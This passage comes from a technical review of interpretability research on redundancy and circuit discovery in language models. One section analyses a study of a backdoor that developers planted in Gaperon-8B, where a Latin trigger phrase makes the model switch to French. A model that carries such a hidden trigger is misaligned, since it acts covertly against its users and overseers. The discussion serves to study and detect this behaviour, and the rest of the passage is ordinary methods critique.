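| Average length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Prompts with a successful hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

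Lengths include the embedding as a step. A hybrid path joins the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts in a distributed and redundant way. They have good evidence that retrieval takes more than one layer. However, a primary path of about five layers out of 32 is a fairly small sufficient set, so "distributed" here means only that no single layer is enough. "Non-contiguous" describes the primary paths in Qwen3 much better than those in LLaMA, two thirds of which skip no layers.

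The evidence for redundancy is harder to assess. If two sets of layers were each sufficient for the behavior and had no layers in common, that would show that no single layer's failure breaks it. But Hochman and colleagues count an alternative path if it differs from the primary one at all, and two paths that share a layer could both fail when that layer does. Their heatmaps show that alternative paths use deeper layers overall, but not that the two paths for a given prompt share no layers.

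The depth of the alternative paths also depends partly on the search, which always makes the longest jump it can. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the Bill Gates activations with copies of the most recent state on the path, the alternative paths in LLaMA ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, but their average length hardly changed. So the number of layers needed appears fairly stable, but which layers the search finds depends on the procedure.

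If a model had two self-contained copies of the mechanism, half of one copy shouldn't work with half of the other. But about a third of prompts have a hybrid path that works, which suggests that, at least for those prompts, the redundancy is closer to the "dense" kind, in which many different subsets of a larger group are enough.

Hochman and colleagues caution that the intact model may never use the deeper paths, which could be remnants of training. In an ordinary run, the earlier layers have already added the needed information to "Angela Merkel" by the time it reaches the deeper layers. The alternative paths therefore show what the deeper layers can do with a less processed name, but they don't show that these layers normally retrieve the fact a second time.

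How much this matters depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know how the model normally recalls the fact should rely on the primary path. Deleting the fact also requires considering unused capacity, which may take over once the primary path is gone, as in self-repair. A direct test would ablate the primary path's layers at the name's positions in an otherwise normal run, then ablate the alternative path's layers as well. If the answer survived the first step and disappeared in the second, the alternative path would be a backup.

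Hochman and colleagues copied the primary path's final state into all later layers and gave every earlier layer the Bill Gates activations. LLaMA then failed on 44.5% of the prompts. In those cases, later tokens must also have depended on the name's earlier states, so we can't say that the fact is simply available at the end of the path.

They suggest that their result explains the mismatch between tracing and editing, because an edit can succeed at any necessary step of the path, whether or not that step retrieves the fact. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with any edits. A test would compare ROME's success at layers on and off the path for each fact. ROME works so well at almost every layer that the difference might be very small.

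### Many small effects and a smooth curve

Researchers also call a computation distributed when no component has a large effect and the effect of restoring the stream rises smoothly from layer to layer. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) use both arguments in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a backdoor in its training data. When an English prompt ends with a certain three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens), the model continues in French.

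Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the phrase with noise, restored activations from the clean run, and measured how much of the logit difference between French and English words came back. They first restored the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve, steepest at layers 4 and 5. They then restored the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6 individually. No head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten best accounted for 20–25% between them. They conclude that the heads assembling the trigger are "genuinely distributed".

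A much smaller mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose three heads, in layers 4, 5 and 6, each carry one of the three words to the last position. Suppose also that one word recovers 3% of the model's preference for French, two words recover 40%, and all three recover 100%. Restoring any one head then recovers 3%. If the whole stream is restored instead, recovery rises smoothly from 3% after layer 4 to 40% after layer 5 and 100% after layer 6. A group of ten heads could match the actual percentages in the same way.

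This alternative is plausible. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and Kulumba and colleagues suggest that different heads carry different words, and that their contributions add up as long as all three words are present. If the model needs all three words, the heads form an AND.

The smooth curve is weaker evidence of a distributed behavior than it seems. Each layer has 32 heads, so a rise over five layers could come from five important heads, one per layer, or from all 160. Averaging over prompts would also smooth the curve if each prompt jumped at a different layer. The curve also depends on how the trigger is corrupted. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with common English words, restoring the stream at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% when they used noise. They say that the steep part at layers 4 and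 5 doesn't depend on the type of corruption, but with common words almost half of the rise has happened by layer 3.

Their explanation is that the noise damages the trigger positions so badly that later heads can't use what has been restored. That damage could also hide the effect of a single head, and they didn't repeat the single-head measurements with ordinary words. They also tested only 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, all in four layers. Those layers didn't include 0 and 17, which looked critical when they blocked attention to the trigger at different layers.

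The two observations do rule out something. If several heads each carried the whole trigger, so that any one was enough, restoring one of them should have recovered much more than 3%, unless the noise prevented it. The small effects therefore count against complete redundancy among these heads. They leave at least three possibilities, which restoring heads together would help to separate:

| Arrangement | Restore the ten best heads together | Restore all 128 heads together | Corrupt one of the best heads in the clean run |
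|---|---|---|---|
| Many heads in layers 3–6 whose effects add up | 20–25% recovery | Close to 100% | Small loss |
| A small group that works only together | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Large loss |
| Important heads in other layers | 20–25% recovery | Well below 100% | Small loss |

The test in the last column takes the least compute, with only one extra run per head, but later heads could compensate and hide some of the loss. For the joint tests, one could restore the best head, then the best two, and so on, and compare each set with random heads from the same layers. The comparison matters because restoring a group of heads, like restoring a window of layers, can also keep corrupted information out. Running every test with ordinary words as well as noise would show whether the noise had hidden a few strong heads.

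The same trigger looks far more localized if the unit is a token position. Corrupting the last position at any one layer removed about 95% or more of the effect. Part of this result was guaranteed, because the last position holds one of the trigger's own tokens and the model's prediction comes from that position. Restoring the final layer's MLP block alone recovered 62% of the effect, so even if many heads assemble the trigger, the step that turns it into French is much more concentrated.

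## Finding several circuits that each suffice

Circuit search uses an algorithm to find a sufficient set, meaning a small part of the network that still does the task with everything else ablated. When researchers repeat the search, they often get very different circuits that work about equally well. This could mean that the model is redundant, that different sets of edges describe the same mechanism, or that the search is building circuits the intact model doesn't use.

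### How the search works

Most methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Each edge carries the output of one component to an input of a later one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. (Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies from there.)

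ACDC, the method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backward from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. Faster methods estimate the effect of every edge from gradients and keep the highest-scoring ones.

Other methods train a mask. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge $e$ gets a trainable number $l_e$. At every step, the algorithm adds random noise to $l_e$ and keeps the edge if the result is positive. It then adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss such as

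$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\sigma(l_e) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}},$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma$ squashes each $l_e$ to a value between 0 and 1. The fidelity term is small when the circuit gives the right answers. The sum is small when the circuit has few edges, and the completeness term is small when the rest of the model *fails* at the task without the circuit.

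The three terms roughly match the usual criteria for a good circuit:

- **Faithfulness** tests whether the circuit is a sufficient set.
- **Minimality** tests whether the circuit contains parts it could do without. In practice, many papers just report the share of edges that it keeps.
- **Completeness** tests whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues' original version is demanding: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the circuit without $K$ should perform as well as the whole model without $K$. Many later studies check only the case where $K$ is the entire circuit, which amounts to asking whether the circuit is a breaking set.

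Of the three tests, completeness is the most useful for detecting redundancy. If a model has two copies of a mechanism, either copy can be faithful and minimal, but neither is complete, because the model still works without it. A circuit that passes all three tests therefore shouldn't have a copy elsewhere in the model.

### Patching the rest of the model or setting it to zero

To test a circuit, the experimenter has to decide what the other edges carry. In a patched test they carry activations from a corrupted prompt, which on the IOI task may still tell the model that a name comes next. If the other edges carry zeros, the circuit has to do everything itself. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, use the word "sheaf" for a circuit that passes this stricter test. (They are a different group from the Chen, Yang and colleagues who sorted connections into AND and OR.)

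On the IOI task, ACDC run at the same threshold produced circuits that averaged 353 edges with patching and 2,195 with zero ablation, for similar accuracy (91% and 88%). A circuit's size therefore means little unless the ablation method is also reported. Zero ablation also sets more than 90% of the edges to zero, so a circuit that passes this test can do the task but may do it differently from the intact model.

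### Twenty circuits for one task

To look for alternatives, Chen and colleagues trained a mask on GPT-2 small, then trained another with an extra penalty for reusing edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $R$ is the set of edges in the earlier circuit. On the IOI task this produced circuit A, with 1,158 edges, and circuit B, with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time with all other edges at zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would give.

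The same procedure found pairs of circuits for eight other tasks, mostly grammatical ones, with accuracies above 91% and overlaps between 5% and 11%. Even without the penalty, two IOI circuits found with different random seeds overlapped by only 18.5%.

They then repeated the penalized IOI search until they had 20 circuits, averaging 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy:

| Circuits found so far | Edges in all of them | Edges in at least one |
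|---|---|---|
| 1 | 918 | 918 |
| 2 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 16 | 11 | 6,732 |
| 20 | 11 | 7,382 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model spreads the task's computation over many partly redundant mechanisms, none of them privileged. They distinguish this from backup heads because they think the alternatives are already active in the intact model. The best argument for their view is that they got similar results in Pythia-160M and with other search methods, including ACDC, which returned different circuits when they changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer.

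Still, the shrinking intersection is weaker evidence than it looks. Twenty unrelated circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges. These share 11, and the number stopped falling after the sixteenth circuit. Those 11 edges also scored over 90% by themselves, so the roughly 900 other edges in a typical circuit add at most ten percentage points. If most of those other edges are interchangeable or useless, two circuits can overlap very little and still depend on the same 11 edges.

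How much two circuits overlap also depends on whether you compare components or connections. Circuits A and B each use about 70% of the model's heads and MLP blocks, and they share 64% of those components. They differ mainly in which connections between components they use.

### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest subset that still worked. They found a single path of three edges that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the values of head L10H7, and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, this path selected the right name 86.7% of the time.

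L10H7 is the Negative Name Mover, which lowers the correct name's score in the intact model. It likely helps the correct name in the three-edge circuit because it has no query or key input there, so it spreads its attention evenly. The head lowers the score of every name it attends to. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so "John" is lowered more and "Mary" scores higher. If this is right, the circuit solves the task, but not in the way the model does. Looking at the head's attention in the three-edge run would be an easy check.

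They also removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They take the first row as evidence that no component is indispensable. But by the definitions of sufficient and breaking sets, $s \le 3$ (if we tolerate an accuracy of 86.7%) and $b \le 2$. The behavior would then be extremely localized for these units, though a breaking set that includes the input to the first MLP block may have little to do with IOI specifically.

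The second row is strange enough to need replication. With the edge from L10H7 to the output cut, the head can affect the answer only through the few components that follow it, so it is hard to see why also cutting the head's input from the first MLP block would lower accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. An accuracy well below 50% also means that the model now favors the wrong name, rather than choosing between the names at random.

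Removing circuit A from the model leaves 93% of circuit B's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. A separate copy of the mechanism should have survived. If the numbers are correct, accuracy falls because the three edges came from the intersection of the circuits, and removing them is enough to break the behavior. Any circuit that contains them therefore passes the completeness test, whatever its other 900 edges do. The search also trains each circuit to pass this test, so passing it isn't independent evidence.

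Chen and colleagues found that when they barred the search from using the three edges, accuracy averaged only 52.3%. The search succeeded again once they split the prompts by whether the correct name comes first or second. They conclude that the edges only seem indispensable because IOI mixes two tasks. However, the split makes the task much easier, because a circuit that always favors the first name would be right on every prompt in one group without computing which name is repeated. Running each circuit on the other group would show whether this happened.

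The example also illustrates a point from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), that the usual search returns one circuit per dataset without checking whether the model handles all the examples in the same way.

### Counting circuits

Chen and colleagues support their reading with a counting argument. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the output. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the number of edges that some very different circuits must have almost the same total effect.

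The argument has a gap, because two circuits can agree with each other and both be wrong. The proof assumes that both stay close to the full model, which is most of what it needs to show. It also counts only 156 edges for a model shaped like GPT-2 small, so the guarantee fails if the test has 156 or more output values to match, such as one logit difference for each of 156 prompts. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it would apply equally to a random network. It therefore supports the idea that a search can assemble working circuits at least as much as the idea that the model contains several.

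Researchers can count the circuits directly in small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly, and each was consistent with an average of 536 assignments of logic gates to its neurons.

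Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

These results show that the usual criteria don't pick out a unique circuit, at least in small networks. They are much weaker evidence of redundancy, because many of the circuits may be nested. A network with one indispensable chain and six edges that make no difference has $2^6 = 64$ perfect circuits, all containing the same chain. Circuits can also be real alternatives, as in the earlier proof about two pathways. The list of all 85 circuits would distinguish these cases, since it determines both $s$ and $b$.

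Stricter requirements seem to leave fewer circuits, so some of the apparent variety comes from loose requirements on the circuit. Méloux and colleagues found fewer interpretations in networks trained to compute several logic functions at once, though the decline stopped at about four functions. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with another mask-training method. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when a circuit only had to get the IOI answer right, and 34% when it had to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary.

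### One mechanism, many circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In their task, the input is a sequence of unrelated words followed by its first five words again, and the model has to predict the sixth. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. For each condition, they ran ACDC three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The copying rule is the same in every condition, so differences between the circuits can't be due to different tasks.

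In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% between two circuits from the same band and 36.6% between two from different bands. Only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs for a band. Yet circuits did about as well on another run's test data as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges that appeared in only one condition recovered none of it alone. But when these edges were added to the edges common to all conditions, they helped the other bands 81–97% as much as they helped their own band.

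To check that the method doesn't always report "same mechanism", they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorized table. In six models, separate ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

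They also swapped residual stream activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This test is less convincing because the swaps worked best in late layers (the last layer in two of the models). By then, the stream at the final position may contain little more than the answer, so the swap could work even if the bands used different mechanisms.

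The main limitation is that two redundant copies of the copying mechanism would also transfer perfectly between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only ablating several circuits together would give specific evidence of redundancy in the model.

### How much the settings matter

Mahale reports that Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. Mahale extended this to seven choices, including the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric and the size threshold, using only settings from published implementations. These settings gave 15,840 combinations, all for GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the size rule.

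The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%. Each circuit also received a short description of its main layers and size class. For the same behavior in the same model, 49% of the circuits counted as "distributed", 38% as "sparse" and the rest as "moderate". The behavior was described as mainly in early layers 48% of the time and mainly in late layers 44% of the time. Two random combinations of settings gave different descriptions 73% of the time.

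Much of this comes from circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the main layers differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random sets of edges. The evaluation metric influenced the description more than any other single choice. This isn't surprising, because one metric measures how well a circuit works alone and another measures how much damage its removal does, so they are closer to measuring $s$ and $b$ than to estimating the same quantity twice.

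Mahale also argues that the circuits can't all express one mechanism, because they get different prompts right. Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and a third of the circuits had just ten edges. A circuit that picks the right one of two names 51% of the time isn't doing the task, so its disagreement with other circuits isn't evidence about the model's mechanism. The large circuits are better evidence because they were usually right. Their kappa was still below 0.05, so their few mistakes overlapped little more than chance would predict. That could reflect different mechanisms, or one mechanism with different edges missing.

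Some searches are much more stable. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs with different seeds and data subsets found circuits that overlapped by 80–100%. This shows that the search is reliable, but not that the circuit is unique, because nothing steered the later runs away from the first circuit.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions if one goes beyond checking that each circuit works:

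| Test | Separate copies in the model | One mechanism, interchangeable edges | Circuits assembled by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on a random network | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds working circuits |
| Remove the circuits one by one, then together | Behavior survives until the last copy goes | Behavior fails once the shared part goes | Little more damage than removing random edges |
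| Swap intermediate values between two circuits | Works only if the copies use the same format | Works | Usually fails |
| Try new kinds of input | Works | Works | Fails if the circuit uses a shortcut |

The random-network test has a partial precedent. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes shuffling some of a trained model's attention weights and its MLP biases, then searching for circuits that reproduce the original model's behavior. The search methods did worse on the shuffled models, as they should. But the shuffling left the MLP weights in place, and ACDC, the method the paper introduces, is less flexible than a trained mask, which can adjust thousands of edges together. Chen and colleagues report no such control for their method. One would be the most useful addition to their paper, since their circuits only have to choose between two answers.

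Bayat Makou and colleagues found that all 75 of their circuits did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size. This comparison rules out the possibility that almost any subgraph works, but not the possibility that a search could find a working subgraph in a network that had never learned the task.

Removing circuits A and B together is uninformative because removing either one already breaks the behavior. A better test would remove only the 1,062 edges that are in A but not B, leaving B and the three-edge core in place. If the model still worked, also removing the edges specific to B would show whether the behavior needs at least one of the two sets. Removing the same number of random edges would show how much of the damage comes just from setting that many edges to zero.

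The experiment on word frequency swapped activations between inputs, not between two circuits running separately. Held-out data is the test with the best record so far. All the accuracy figures for the 75 copying circuits come from sequences that the search hadn't used. But these sequences had the same format as the ones it had used, so they wouldn't necessarily expose a shortcut that works for the whole format.

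### Disjoint sets that flip an answer

Researchers can exhaustively test small groups of neurons in a real language model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, showed that removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) then investigated how many neurons such a change needs, using three smaller models and two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba as the main character and Scar as his father's killer.

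For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counted as flipped when the score for "Simba" exceeded the score for "Scar". Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, and Yavuz tested them all:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
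| Size of the smallest flipping subset | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Smallest flipping subset for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. The evidence for the disjoint subsets comes from comparing scores, and Yavuz didn't check them by having the model write out its answer.

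The subsets in these results are closer to breaking sets than to circuits that each suffice, because they are sufficient to *change* the answer, not to produce it. Disjoint sufficient sets make $b$ large. If a model instead has $m$ disjoint breaking sets, every sufficient set needs at least one member of each, so $s \ge m$. Disjoint flipping subsets therefore suggest that the original answer depends on several neurons together, not that the model has spare copies. The comparison with breaking sets is imperfect because patching also adds information. The score for the first-step answer typically rose by about as much as the score for the correct answer fell.

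Whether there are disjoint subsets that each suffice also depends on the initial margin between the two answers, even if the neurons and their effects stay the same. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be split into three separate sets that each suffice. If it starts at 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap.

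The data fit this pattern. The neurons' individual effects accounted for most of the variation between subsets, although their combined effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum. Among the 28 flipped questions, disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results and treats the finding as exploratory.

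## Controls for specificity and consistency

Suppose someone ablates 12 neurons and a model gets worse at naming capital cities. The neurons may help the model find the capital. But losing any 12 neurons might have done the same damage, or the model might need these 12 for nearly everything it does. They might also matter for only a few of the questions, or supply the same signal whatever the question is. Separating these explanations takes comparisons with random units, with other tasks, and with other inputs of the same task:

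| Comparison | Rival explanation | Expected result if the rival is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate random units of the same number and type | Any damage of this size hurts the task | Random units do much less harm |
| Measure other tasks after the ablation | The model needs the units for most tasks | Other tasks survive |
| Repeat the search on other inputs of the task | The units matter for only a few inputs | The search keeps finding the same units |
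| Give the units their activations from another input of the task | The units supply a constant signal | The answer changes |

The last two rows both use other inputs. Repeating the search on those inputs measures consistency. Swapping in their activations is a content-matched control, because the replacement values are normal for the task and differ from the originals only in the information they carry about the particular input.

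### Neurons that pass the random control

Before the experiment on two-step questions, Yavuz ran a simpler one on Qwen3-0.6B, in which the model chose between two capitals labeled A and B. For each of ten questions, Yavuz picked 12 neurons from two layers for their effect under zero ablation, then changed their activations in several ways:

| Intervention | Fall in the margin between the right and wrong letter |
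|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% |
| Set 12 random neurons from the same layers to zero | 0% |
| Use values from questions with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Use values from questions with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Use the average over other capital questions | 0% |

The neurons seem to encode neither the country nor the correct letter, although the first two rows, which are what most papers report, look convincing on their own. Zeroing the same neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But their activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53, so zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options.

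The constant signal could still relate to capitals or to two-option questions. All the replacement values came from capital questions in the same format, so they can't distinguish these possibilities from a signal the model needs for every task. Replacement values from a different task would help distinguish them.

The two-step questions gave a different result. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing a selected group of neurons lowered the margin by a median of 131%, enough for the wrong answer to overtake the right one, and replacing the group's values with those from another question lowered it by 137%. Those neurons therefore carry something that varies between questions. A random control alone would not have revealed this difference between the two experiments.

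### Double dissociation and its limits

Comparing the effects of ablation across tasks is difficult because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) describes a small network that repeats words. Ablating its hidden units one at a time generally caused somewhat more errors on invented words than on real ones, which the paper calls a single dissociation. The network might have a separate route for invented words, or invented words might just be easier to disrupt. Ablating one unit raised the error rate to as much as 80% for both kinds of word, so that unit was important but not specific to either kind.

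Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains that this occurs when one lesion (A) impairs only the first function and another (B) impairs only the second. This rules out the simplest account based on difficulty, in which both functions draw on a single resource and having more of it never hurts. Under that account, if the first function is worse after lesion A than after lesion B, lesion A must have left less of the resource. The second function then can't be better after A than after B, however easy it is.

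But ruling out a single resource doesn't establish separate modules. The best-known counterexample is Plaut's (1995) *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, which *Commentary on Thomas* summarizes. Plaut trained a network to map written words to meanings through feed-forward connections and recurrent ones, which feed activity back into the network. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections. Damaging the feed-forward connections impaired performance more on abstract words, while damaging the recurrent ones impaired it more on concrete words.

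Suppose abstract words get 70% of their support from the feed-forward connections and 30% from the recurrent ones, while concrete words get 40% and 60%. Removing the feed-forward connections would hurt abstract words more, and removing the recurrent ones would hurt concrete words more, although both kinds of word use both sets. This dissociation is evidence that the two sets contribute in different proportions, but not that either set is used by only one kind of word. That conclusion also requires the loss on the other task to be close to zero, so the size of that loss matters as much as its direction.

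Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with one route and one mechanism that still produced them, which the paper attributes to the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough networks at random, a few will look selectively impaired in each direction. Someone who tests a thousand attention heads on several tasks and reports the most selective ones runs the same risk, unless they measure the effect again on new data. *Systemic neuropsychology* suggests that compensation after the damage could also cause apparent double dissociations, and self-repair could play the same role in a language model. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged on its merits. That seems right for language models too,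 although researchers can repeat a lesion on a model as often as they like.

### Dissociations between tasks in language models

The largest search for such dissociations is by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Gradients gave an estimate of how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference, and Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. They then gave those neurons their values from the paired prompts and measured the damage to every *other* task:

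| Source of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Comparing sets of neurons selected for different tasks is a stronger control than ablating random neurons, because the sets are all the same size and each matters for some task. Ablating each set mainly impaired tasks in its own domain, and zero and mean ablation gave similar results. The pattern also depends on whether the model can do the tasks. In GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, the same analysis separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Shared vocabulary within each domain therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

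"Modular" still overstates how cleanly the neurons divide by domain. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Most of the top neurons for one reasoning task are therefore not top neurons for another task in the same domain. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would predict.

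In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared circuits in five models for five formal tasks, which test the form of language, such as grammar, and five functional tasks, which require reasoning or knowledge. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks or with each other, so by this measure there is no single language circuit. But when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks, circuits did better on tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. The experiments on repeated circuit searches found that different edges can implement one mechanism, so low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, and running a circuit on another task is a better test.

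### Components recur, neurons are specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured consistency and specificity in the same experiment. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colors of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenging halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

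For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with a gradient-based estimate of its patching effect and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the units that appear in at least half of the 1,000 circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

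They then set $S$ to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. As a matched control, they ablated the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks, chosen at random from outside $S$. They define necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating $S$ instead of the control, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy lost on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

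$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

This measure is zero when removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task as much as removing the task's own circuit. The experiment was run twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units ("components") and once with single MLP neurons. It used two scoring methods: EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs, and RelP, which modifies how gradients pass through the network.

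| Units and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Ablating a task's component circuit did more damage than the matched control on every task except Boolean logic, so most of the circuits would pass the usual test. But ablating the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage. This may be because the circuits share components. Under EAP-IG, all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the beginning-of-text token, a common pattern with no obvious connection to any task.

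The size of the components explains part of this result. The Gemma models have 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 components, and at least 93.5% of their EAP-IG circuits consisted of MLP blocks. At typical rates of reuse, a task's circuit would include about 20 of the 26 blocks. Any two sets of 20 blocks share at least 14, and a model that loses 20 MLP blocks will probably fail at every task and so show no gap. A circuit of that size also leaves only about six blocks for the random control, so the matching can't have been exact in these models, and their necessity scores may be too high.

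A further experiment partly avoids this problem. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately ablated the shared components and the components exclusive to one task, using only those that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to a task generally hurt the other tasks as much as that task. But ablating those exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so one of the six tasks seems to depend on components of its own.

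The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (on a scale from 0 to 1), whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of ablation mattered much less. Ablating with averages instead of zeros gave accuracy losses that correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation, and the EAP-IG gap for components was still only 1.6 points.

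The neuron results support localization more than the low reuse suggests. A reuse of 3.9% means that the task's circuit contains between 0.4% and 0.8% of the model's neurons, because each prompt's circuit is 10% of the neurons and each shared neuron appears in at least half of the prompts. Ablating a task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task about 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The exception was IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This is less surprising if the task depends mainly on attention heads, as it does in GPT-2 small.

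### The averaging problem

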